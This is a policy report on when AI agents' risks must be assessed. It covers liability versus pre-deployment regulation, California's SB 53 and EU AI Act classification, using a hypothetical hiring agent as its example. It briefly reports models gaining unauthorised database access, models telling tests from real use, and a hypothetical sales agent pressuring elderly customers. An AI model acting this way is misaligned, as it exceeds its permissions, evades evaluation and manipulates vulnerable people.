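# Regulating autonomous AI agents and deciding when their risks must be assessed

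## What an AI agent is and who answers for it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools that change things outside itself, without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to write and run software, answer customers, pay invoices and screen job applicants. An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone reviews it. Governments are therefore working out when the companies that build and use agents must assess the risks, and who pays if an agent still causes harm. A pre-deployment risk assessment means finding, estimating and judging, before deployment, the harms a system could cause. Deployment is the moment when a model or an agent becomes available to users outside the company that developed it.

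Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the research literature in *Defining AI Agents* and found no standard definition. The leading AI companies also emphasize different features. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes them as systems in which a large language model, the kind of AI that reads and produces text, directs its own process and tool use. A program that always runs the same ten steps might meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's. EU law does not define the term, as the European Commission notes in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD reserves the related phrase "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents.

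Defining an agent by what it does avoids most of this difficulty. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five characteristics. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls outside software to do them, carries out the intermediate steps without approval for each, changes something outside itself (such as by sending an email, editing a record or making a payment), and adjusts its plan based on the results. Most of these are matters of degree, so anyone sorting agents from other software must pick a cut-off. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of prominent agents, required at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and the ability to write to a computer as well as read from it. Together with tests of reach and public availability, those cut-offs reduced 95 candidates to 30.

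### From advice to action

An AI agent is built around a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The model only produces output, mostly text. The rest of the agent consists of tools, such as a web browser or a database connection, and the code that connects them to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by some 30 countries, calls these tools and code "scaffolding". When the model's text contains a request to use a tool, the code runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces its next request. This loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it.

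A passive tool responds once and waits. If a recruiter pastes a CV into a chatbot and asks for a score, nothing happens to the applicant until the recruiter acts on the score. According to Staufer and colleagues, a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) places the change at the point where software carries out a whole workflow under supervision. From that point, a failure is an unwanted action rather than bad advice, though a supervisor who can step in and undo actions still limits the damage.

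### Degrees of autonomy

Developers decide how much a person stays involved. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. The paper separates autonomy from capability, since a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult someone before every action. It names its five levels after the user's role. In recruitment, the levels would look something like this.

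| Level | Role of the user | In recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The recruiter does the ranking and asks for a summary of a CV when one would help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Recruiter and agent divide the pile between them, and the recruiter can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent works through the pile and asks the recruiter what to value; the recruiter can request changes |
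| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the recruiter only when it gets stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential step |
| 5 | Observer | The recruiter can read the log and press an emergency off-switch |

Level 1 barely fits the definition of an agent, and Staufer and colleagues required at least level 2 for their catalogue.

An agent's autonomy is separate from how much it can reach. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator, so it has high autonomy and could do very little damage. Another agent might have dozens of tools but ask before using any of them. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether someone can undo an action depends on the action itself. A manager's approval, for example, does not make a sent email easier to recall.

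### One application, three companies

A hypothetical hiring agent reads 2,000 job applications a month for a large employer, ranks the candidates, writes to them and books interviews. Three organisations are involved. The model developer trained the general-purpose model the agent runs on. The agent provider, a software company, built the agent around that model and sells it. The employer is the deployer, meaning that it uses the agent under its own authority.

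An application for a warehouse job arrives at ten at night and starts the agent without anyone at the employer doing anything. The agent provider's code sends the CV, the employer's criteria and a list of available tools to the model on the developer's servers. The model's first reply is a request for the job description, which the code fetches from the employer's personnel database and sends back. Further replies produce a score and a place in the ranking, and the code records both in the database. The candidate has scored well, so the next request is for the hiring manager's calendar. The agent tries Thursday at nine, gets an error because someone has just taken the slot, and books Friday instead. It sends the invitation at four minutes past ten. If the score had been slightly lower, the agent would have sent a rejection without any person reading the CV.

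This example is ordinary. Nannini and colleagues list much the same actions for recruitment agents, and Staufer and colleagues found that business agents often run at levels 3 to 5 after deployment, triggered by an event such as a new email. The hiring agent runs at level 4, and its employer has not asked to approve letters.

The model developer sees the separate requests and perhaps little else. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models, reports that the company could not reliably link its customers' requests into whole sessions, and that a person might review an agent's work later without Anthropic being able to observe it. So the developer of the model behind the hiring agent may process thousands of CVs without learning what share of applicants the employer rejected. But it does control the model's behaviour for all customers at once.

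The agent provider picks the model, writes the standing instructions, connects the tools and decides what each tool may do. It does not know how the developer trained the model, and it cannot foresee every employer's circumstances. The employer knows the jobs and the applicants, sets the criteria, chooses which steps need approval and can switch the agent off, but it cannot look inside the model. Staufer and colleagues describe the same gap in HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to put together their own agents. They describe the finished agent as the joint work of two parties, neither of which has a full view of the other's part.

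Sometimes one company fills two of the roles. OpenAI supplies both the model and the agent in ChatGPT Agent, and an employer with enough programmers could build its own hiring agent. Other companies, such as the maker of the calendar software, fill none. The applicant probably knows the least. For 21 of the 30 agents in their catalogue, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that the agent is an AI, and business platforms generally leave that duty to the customer.

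### Four assumptions behind rules for tools

Legislators who wrote rules for tools could assume that a product has a fixed purpose, that it stays the same after sale, that a person stands between its output and any effect, and that one party is clearly responsible. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find versions of these assumptions in European AI law. They think these may be workable for much conventional AI but become unreliable with agents.

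Regulators use a product's purpose to judge how dangerous it is likely to be, and testers use it to decide what to test. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe a range of agents, from specialists in one task to generalists that shift between domains. The hiring agent was marketed as a recruitment product, but it has access to the employer's mailbox, calendar and personnel database. A manager could tell it to rank current staff for redundancy, and it might well do so without any new software and without the agent provider being told. The provider can guard against this by blocking certain requests or withholding certain tools, and Staufer and colleagues found that business agents tend to have a narrower range of actions than others. How far an agent's purpose can be treated as fixed therefore depends partly on the provider's choices.

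An agent may also change after it is approved. The model developer can replace the model with a newer version, the provider can rewrite the instructions, and the employer can connect a new database, all in the same month. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A new tool or working environment would invalidate the certificate until the developer renews it. A change of environment alone can make a large difference. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. After a poor first attempt, better models and oversight tools substantially improved the results in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then went to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is a single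 anecdote, but an employer who buys a hiring agent because it tested well at another firm faces a similar risk.

Requiring approval for every step would mean that a person checks the agent's output before it takes effect, but this would be slow. If a recruiter spent five minutes on each of 2,000 applications a month, checking them would take about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job, and the employer presumably bought the agent to save that time. Feng and colleagues also warn that disengaged users may approve actions without real scrutiny. Anthropic reports that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run with automatic approval of everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users, which Anthropic interprets as a move from approving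 actions beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong.

Human intervention works well enough when an agent writes code, since a programmer can usually restore the earlier version, but less well when it sends letters. Anthropic estimated that, in a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, 73% involved a person in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible. These averages are a poor guide to recruitment, because Claude itself classified the calls and almost half came from software engineering. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and the hiring agent sends a similar email to every candidate it accepts or rejects.

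The remaining question is who is responsible for what an agent does. Suppose the agent rejects a well-qualified candidate because its model misread a CV laid out in two columns. The provider never tested that layout, and the employer decided that rejections needed no review. The model's developer, the provider and the employer can each blame the other two with some justification. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which control and knowledge are divided among several parties and none has a complete view of the risk. A legislature can still make one of them answer for the result, but that party may lack the means to fulfil its duty. An employer required to manage the agent's risks, for example, may not have access to the technical information it would need.

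### When an assessment can fall due

*Ex ante* rules apply before harm occurs and include tests, approvals and required safeguards. *Ex post* rules, such as liability, fines and recalls, apply after harm. An ex ante rule might require the agent provider to check the hiring agent for discrimination before selling it, while an ex post rule might let a rejected candidate sue. Legal systems commonly use both, and an assessment can serve either kind.

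The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" about when to act. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma differs at each point in an agent's lifecycle where a law could require a risk assessment.

- Before training, the model developer has a plan, data and computing power, but no model to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, so an assessment at this stage is mostly a forecast. Nobody may yet have thought of the hiring agent.
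- Before internal use, the model exists and the developer's staff can test it. Internal use means that the company puts the model to work on its own business, where an agent can already do damage. Outsiders see very little of this stage.
- Before deployment, there is a finished product to examine. For the hiring agent this point comes twice, once when the developer offers the model to other companies and again when the provider offers the agent to employers. Only the second assessment can cover the tools and instructions, and even that one comes before anyone has connected the agent to a particular employer's database. Test results also have limits, because it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.
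- After a change, an earlier assessment may no longer describe the agent. The change could be a new model version, another tool, a different purpose or a higher level of autonomy. Someone has to notice it first, and the party that makes the change is often not the one that did the assessment.
- After an incident, assessors have evidence from real use. They can look for the cause and judge whether the agent may go on running, which makes the exercise ex ante with respect to the next applicant. For the people it has already turned away, it comes too late to prevent the harm. It also depends on records, and in the case of the misread CV the model developer, the agent provider and the employer would each hold only some of them.

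## Choosing between checks before deployment and correction after harm

Lawmakers who want to limit the harm from AI agents first have to decide how much to rely on checks before deployment and how much on making someone pay after harm occurs. Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, analyzed these two approaches in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), a working paper published in a journal in 1984. He compares them on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

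### Shavell's four factors

People who create a risk often know more about it than a regulator does, which favours liability. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell gives the example of someone chopping down a tree in a backyard. No agency could know the chance that the tree will hit a neighbour's garage, but the person cutting it has a fair idea. A regulator may know more when judging a risk takes special expertise, such as epidemiology.

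The case for regulation is stronger when the party at fault cannot pay or may never face a claim. A dam collapse can cost more than the dam's owner is worth, and the owner has no financial reason to guard against losses it will never have to cover. A patient with lung cancer cannot easily tell whether to blame a workplace, medical X-rays or nature. When a harm falls on thousands of people, each may have lost too little to make suing worthwhile.

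Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation. Courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to check every firm, including those that would never have hurt anyone.

The companion paper turns everything except administrative cost into a formula. Let *x* be what a firm spends on precautions, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm if an accident happens. Society does best when the firm chooses *x* to minimise

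*x + p(x) × h*

A firm that faces only liability has a different sum in mind. If *q* is the probability that victims sue and *y* is everything the firm owns, it minimises

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

where *min(h, y)* means the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. Unless a lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay in full, it spends too little on precautions.

Regulators cannot observe *h* for each firm, so they set one standard to suit the average. Low-risk firms then spend too much and high-risk firms too little. Regulation alone therefore works better than liability alone when *q* or *y* is low enough, or when firms are so alike that one standard suits them all.

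### A large harm and a small one

Suppose a company's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage, perhaps by corrupting payment records at many banks at once. The company can pay at most $50 million, and victims trace the damage to the company 40% of the time. A safeguard costing $1 million a year would halve the chance of an accident.

Expected damage is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million a year. The safeguard costs $1 million and cuts expected damage to $2.5 million, saving society $2.5 million. The company's expected liability is 1% × 40% × $50 million, or $200,000 a year, and the safeguard cuts it to $100,000. Liability alone will not get the safeguard installed, because no company would spend $1 million to save $100,000.

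Lawmakers might instead try to fix liability by making agents easier to trace or by requiring insurance. The table gives the company's yearly saving from the safeguard in each case, assuming the insurer's premium reflects the risk.

| Amount the company or its insurer can pay | Share of accidents traced | Company's saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | $100,000 |
| $50 million | 100% | $250,000 |
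| $500 million | 40% | $1 million |
| $500 million | 100% | $2.5 million |

With perfect tracing alone, the safeguard would still cost the company far more than it saves. Full insurance alone would make the company indifferent to buying it, and only an improvement in both would make it clearly worth buying. Concern for its reputation would add little, because the company has only its $50 million value to lose. Even if every accident wiped it out, the safeguard would be worth $250,000 a year to its owners. A rule requiring the safeguard leaves society better off as long as the rule itself costs less than $1.5 million a year to run, which is the $2.5 million saving minus the price of the safeguard.

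A much smaller problem is that the hiring agent sometimes invites candidates to interviews on days when the office is closed. This happens to 50 people a year across all the provider's customers, and each loses $200 in fares and wages, so the total harm is $10,000 a year. Candidates can easily prove the mistake by showing the invitation, and the provider reimburses 90% of them. A calendar check costing $2,000 a year would halve the number of mistakes. It would prevent $5,000 of harm and save the provider $4,500 in reimbursements, so the provider buys it without a regulator's involvement.

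If the law instead required prior approval at a cost of $100,000 a year, the approval would cost ten times as much as all the harm it could prevent. The result depends on candidates getting their money back. Few people would go to court over $200, but a simple refund process is enough. The provider saves money by running the calendar check as long as it reimburses more than 40% of the candidates.

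### How agents change the comparison

An agent can turn a small harm into a large one by repeating it. Suppose 500 employers use the hiring agent and each receives 2,000 applications a month, for a total of one million. If the model misreads CVs laid out in two columns and wrongly rejects 1% of applicants, 10,000 people a month lose their chance at a job. A careless recruiter affects one employer's candidates, but copies of an agent that run on the same model tend to make the same mistake everywhere at once, and they work fast. If a complaint takes a year to lead to a correction, the total reaches 120,000 people, and the provider may be unable to compensate them all. But a single test before sale could find the flaw, and a single update could fix it, for all 500 employers.

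Each rejected applicant would still have trouble bringing a claim. Applicants may not know that an agent handled their application, and those who find out must work out which of three companies was at fault.

Shavell's formula treats every harm as a sum of money, which works better for a damaged garage than for some of the harms agents can cause. A court can award lost wages to a rejected applicant but can rarely give them the job two years later. High enough damages could still deter a firm from causing irreversible harm, though they would do less for the victim.

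Nobody knows much about how agents will behave in new settings. The companies that build them know more than regulators do about any one product, but no single company sees how agents behave across all products. An extension in Shavell's paper may apply here. It assumes that firms know their own circumstances while the regulator knows something about the danger common to all of them, and it finds that regulation does better when firms underestimate that common danger. An agency that collected incident reports from hundreds of companies might learn about such a danger. Without the reports, it would have to set a single standard for agents that range from calendar assistants to software with access to bank accounts, and the standard would fit many of them badly.

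Administrative cost is the factor that most clearly counts against prior checks. A bridge needs approval once, but the hiring agent might change several times in a month, and regulators would have to decide each time whether to review it again. Lawsuits are also expensive when three companies blame one another and every side needs a software expert, but there are far fewer lawsuits than updates.

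### The Collingridge dilemma

Knowledge of a technology's risks tends to improve with time, but waiting for it can make the technology harder to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in a 1980 book. Genus and Stirling quote his central claim in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, while people can still control a technology, they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and by the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Before the hiring agent goes on sale, people can only guess at its effect on real applicants. Once 500 employers have let their recruiters go and rebuilt their procedures around it, withdrawing it would leave them unable to hire.

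According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge's book recommends maintaining control by keeping several technical options open, making decisions easy to correct, and preferring many small units to a few large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. An employer could apply this by starting the agent in one department and keeping enough recruiters to take over. But if most agents run on a handful of models, society has fewer options than there are products.

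The historical record is more encouraging than the dilemma implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, examines forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds several kinds of success. In one, the technology is new but causes harm in a familiar way, so regulators know what to measure. In another, as with civil aviation and nuclear power, a few competent organisations run the systems and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Late control has also worked. Tighter rules on American coal plants helped cut estimated yearly deaths from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. Many people still died while the rules were being tightened, and the article counts late control as a success only if the damage does not suddenly become irreversible.

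Agents belong partly in each group. Discrimination in hiring is a familiar harm, and an assessor can compare selection rates between groups of applicants whether a person or an agent did the selecting. A general-purpose agent that can use any website is closer to the article's hard cases, which include technologies with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities. The industry that trains the most capable models has few companies, as aviation does, but many companies deploy agents.

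Acting later also requires some preparation. Winter and Bullock, who assume that very powerful AI is possible, argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments need years to build institutions that could govern it, so they cannot wait until it arrives. The same point applies to ordinary agents, since a regulator cannot investigate an incident next year without staff who understand the logs.

### Requiring an assessment first

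The European Union's AI Act is the main example of mandatory checks before deployment. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, describes it as the world's first comprehensive attempt to impose *ex ante* controls according to the level of risk. The Act is justified by both precaution, which means acting against serious or irreparable harm while the evidence is still uncertain, and proportionality, which means sparing low-risk systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for sifting CVs, must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. If they cannot, Teichmann concludes, they should not deploy the system. A Hoover Institution working paper reports that governments, international bodies and a significant part of the AI research community have called for oversight and mandatory testing, and in some cases for approval before release.

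This is the right response to the $500 million example, where the company has almost no reason of its own to be careful. It is harder to apply when nobody can say what counts as safe enough. Teichmann points out that the AI Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable bias and leaves much of that judgement to developers, standards bodies and regulators. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) raises the same difficulty about proposals to make AI companies evaluate their internal models before using them to build new ones, because somebody has to set the criteria and decide whether a model meets them.

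Prior checks also cause delay, which can itself be harmful. ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, argues that the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process, designed for physical devices that stay the same, conflicts with diagnostic software that keeps learning. Suppose the hiring agent's provider finds a way to read two-column CVs, but the new version must wait two months for approval. At 10,000 wrongful rejections a month, the agent would wrongly reject another 20,000 people during the wait. A fast track for repairs would help, although someone would have to decide which updates are repairs.

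An assessment can also reassure people who ought to stay worried. An employer who sees a certificate, for example, may stop reading a sample of the rejection letters. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that formal assessments of new technologies and of environmental impacts have rarely guided decisions as their designers hoped, and have often become mere procedural requirements. In the $500 million example, if the assessment leads to the safeguard in only one case out of three, the net benefit drops from $1.5 million to $500,000 a year before counting the cost of the assessment, and false confidence could eliminate the rest. A later section covers the limits of tests before release.

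The cost of an assessment also weighs more heavily on small firms. An approval that costs $100,000 adds $200 per customer for a provider with 500 customers and $10,000 for a provider with ten. The venture capital firm a16z similarly argues that differing state laws will make it harder for startups to keep up with larger companies. It has an interest in this argument because it invests in startups, but the arithmetic holds regardless. The usual remedy is to exempt small firms, but in Shavell's terms this has a drawback, because small firms are also the least able to pay for the harm they cause.

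### Gathering evidence first

California considered something close to prior assessment, then chose a lighter approach. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most capable models to assess risks and put safeguards in place before release. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, which led to an expert working group. The group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) introduced the approach its supporters call "trust but verify", and the state passed a narrower law, SB 53, the same year.

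Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, present this reasoning as an answer to the evidence dilemma described earlier, the choice between acting too soon and acting too late. AI companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use the findings to write better rules. This addresses the Collingridge dilemma fairly directly, because it tries to produce knowledge while control is still possible. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

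Support for the approach has spread beyond California. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, with laws or bills along these lines in five states. A later section covers what these laws require.

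Critics doubt the "verify" half. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Ziosi and colleagues themselves think California needs to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. R Street, by contrast, warns in *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* that detailed disclosures could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and burden companies with compliance work.

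Disclosure by model developers leaves a further gap for agents, because it produces evidence about models. Although it would probably reveal a model's tendency to gain unauthorised access to external databases, which Ziosi and colleagues say has happened, it would probably miss a hiring agent that rejects people with two-column CVs, because the model developer does not see whom employers reject. Lawmakers who want that evidence would need to get it from agent providers and deployers.

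### Relying on liability and existing law

Some people would rather apply each industry's existing laws than regulate models. Lorica takes this position by default, but acknowledges thinking that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026), also published by AEI, argues more mildly that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it at the developers, who cannot manage it alone. a16z wants states to regulate only harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud, and to leave rules about building models to Congress.

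Relying on existing law has clear advantages for the hiring agent. Employment regulators know what discrimination looks like, and a candidate's complaint concerns the employer's decision, whatever software produced it. But existing law can be burdensome. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on uses can be as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so, though it finds serious objections to both approaches. Advocates of rules on models argue that these concentrate the burden on developers and leave users freer. Relying on existing law means accepting its checks before deployment as well as its lawsuits. In an example from ICLE, aviation rules on pilot certification assume a human operator and so prevent the approval of autonomous systems.

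The more serious objection, contained in Shavell's formula, is that liability gives a company a reason to be careful only to the extent that victims can identify it and it can pay. Supporters of this position can answer by proposing compulsory insurance and better records, and the table above suggests they would need both. These are also duties that apply before any harm occurs, though they are much lighter than approval.

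### Using both together

Most risky products are subject to both safety rules before sale and liability after harm. A drug company, for example, has to test a medicine before selling it and can still be sued afterwards. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) observed in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that economists tended to treat the two as substitutes, and sought to explain why governments combine them.

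Shavell had already offered one explanation. If firms must meet a minimum standard and also pay for harm, those that pose larger risks will often take more precautions than the standard requires because they fear being sued. The regulator can then set a lower standard so that low-risk firms spend less. In Shavell's numerical example, firms could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best standard without liability requires each to spend $86.12 on precautions. With liability added, the best standard falls to $70 if firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, and to $76 if they have $70,000 and a 65% chance. At $60,000 and 50%, it returns to $86.12 because liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard.

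Kolstad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that firms go bankrupt or avoid being sued. They consider negligence, under which a firm pays only if a court later decides that it took too little care. The firm has to guess how much care the court will require. When it is only slightly unsure, a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of losing, so it takes more care than society needs. When it has almost no idea, extra care reduces that chance only slightly, so it takes too little. They give car accidents as an example of little uncertainty and genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty. AI agents seem closer to genetic engineering as it was at the time of the paper.

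A minimum standard makes firms more careful, which helps if they were taking too little care and makes matters worse if they were already taking too much. Where it helps, Kolstad and colleagues find that regulators should generally set the standard below the level of care they ultimately want, because the threat of a lawsuit leads firms to take the remaining care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) considered the original argument a conjecture and completed it. These results assume simplified firms and regulators who enforce their standards perfectly, so they indicate the direction of an effect better than its size.

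For a company worth $50 million whose agent could do $500 million of damage, the fear of lawsuits gives very little extra reason to be careful, so lawmakers have to set the required standard almost as high as if no one could sue. They can do without a standard for missed interviews. Discrimination by the hiring agent falls between these two cases. A required comparison of selection rates before sale would catch the known kinds of failure. Liability would give the provider a reason to look for others, such as the two-column CV, if rejected applicants can find out what happened to them.

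## Working out which EU rules an agent falls under

The EU's AI Act requires extensive checks before deployment, but most of them apply only to certain systems, so a company that builds or buys an agent has to classify it first. The company asks whether the agent is an AI system in the legal sense, whether the Act bans any of its uses, whether it is high-risk, and whether people have a right to know they are dealing with AI. It then has to work out which duties are its own.

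The EU rules that apply to an agent partly changed when the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act, mainly to delay and simplify its rules. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

### Agents as AI systems

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues find that an agent meets every part of this definition. The definition covers both agents that ask permission for every action and agents that never ask. An agent influences its environment whenever it sends an email or edits a database.

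The European Commission also holds that the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model cover agents, so the rules for both apply even though agents are not a separate category. The Commission calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary" and says it will consider further strategies if the risks require them. A provider can therefore be fairly sure that the Act covers its agent, but less sure how regulators will apply a particular duty to it.

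Two sets of rules apply to the hiring agent because it runs on another company's model. The rules for general-purpose models bind the model developer, and the rules for AI systems bind the agent provider and the employer. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties, which a later section covers. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Act applies to any company that puts a system on the EU market, wherever that company is based.

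### Banned uses

Article 5 bans nine practices. The list on the European Commission's *AI Act* page includes social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images and emotion recognition at work. The hiring agent does none of these things, but its provider would risk breaching the ban on emotion recognition by adding a feature that scored how nervous candidates looked in video interviews.

For agents in general, the Commission highlights the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Both bans cover a system's effects as well as its aims. If a sales agent with a target for renewals starts pressing confused elderly customers until they sign, its provider cannot defend itself simply by saying that nobody programmed the agent to do so. The provider may need to build in safeguards beforehand.

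The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks it by selling a system for that purpose, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider's stated purpose does not decide whether the ban applies, though it matters much more for high-risk systems.

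### High-risk uses and intended purpose

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, as some medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it.

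The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This is easy to identify for a program that sorts CVs. But a general office agent with a browser, a mailbox and access to files can sort CVs, mark exams or assess loan applications, and its provider may have intended none of these uses. If regulators accepted the provider's description without question, any provider could avoid the high-risk rules by leaving out the sensitive uses. But judging agents only by their capabilities would make nearly every general agent high-risk, including those that people use to plan holidays.

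The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) treat an agent as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. The agent's intended purpose then includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A line in the terms of service that excludes recruitment makes no difference if the provider's website shows the agent shortlisting candidates. To stay outside the high-risk rules, the provider has to describe the limits on the agent's use clearly and consistently in all its materials.

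Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this clarification, because it had been unclear whether authorities could look beyond a provider's label. But the draft test depends more on how the provider presents the agent than on what the agent can do. A provider with careful documentation could sell an agent that ranks CVs well and still keep it out of the high-risk category.

The guidelines still appear to be a draft in early December 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Regulators will probably still use it as their starting point, so a company that classifies its agent differently should record its reasons.

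### Narrow exemptions

A provider can decide for itself to exempt an Annex III system that does only minor work. The system must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, check past decisions for patterns, or prepare for a later assessment. The European Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly. No exemption is available if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or reliability. The provider documents its decision before the system goes on the market and registers the system in an EU database.

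The draft guidelines give examples from recruitment. A system that converts CVs to a common file format, or sorts degrees into standard categories, only prepares for an assessment, while one that scores candidates' suitability is making an assessment. A program that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a recruiter is exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk, because its choice affects who can get the job.

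Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Human involvement cannot change what the system is for, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

Splitting an agent into parts would not avoid the high-risk rules either. The hiring agent's provider might package its CV reader, scorer and calendar tool as three systems and claim that only the scorer is high-risk. The Commission would assess them together because they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, and its draft gives agentic systems as an example. Read literally, one paragraph of the draft goes further and denies the exemptions to any component of an agentic system. The Commission may not have meant this, since the draft elsewhere allows exemptions for functions that are genuinely separable.

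### When a deployer becomes the provider

Suppose an employer buys a general office agent whose provider has consistently excluded recruitment as a use, but the personnel department uses it to rank applicants anyway. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. So does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The employer would therefore be responsible for risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

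The 2026 amendment is meant to help such companies comply. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that specific system, but it must give the company that has taken its place enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing. The European Parliament and Council also made failure to do so punishable by fines.

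This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, as the provider in this example did. The statements that kept the agent out of the high-risk category also exempt its provider from helping, so the employer has all the duties but does not get the documents. In practice, the employer would have to stop using the agent for recruitment or buy one made for the purpose. This result is defensible if employers know the rule, but an employer that does not know it could use an unassessed hiring agent for months, and the original provider would have little reason to check.

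It is also unclear how much it takes to change a system's purpose. A personnel department that sends every application through the agent has presumably changed its purpose, while a manager who pastes in three CVs one afternoon may not have. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle the question.

If the provider had instead advertised the agent for "every department" without consistent exclusions, the agent would have been high-risk from the start, and the provider would have been responsible for it.

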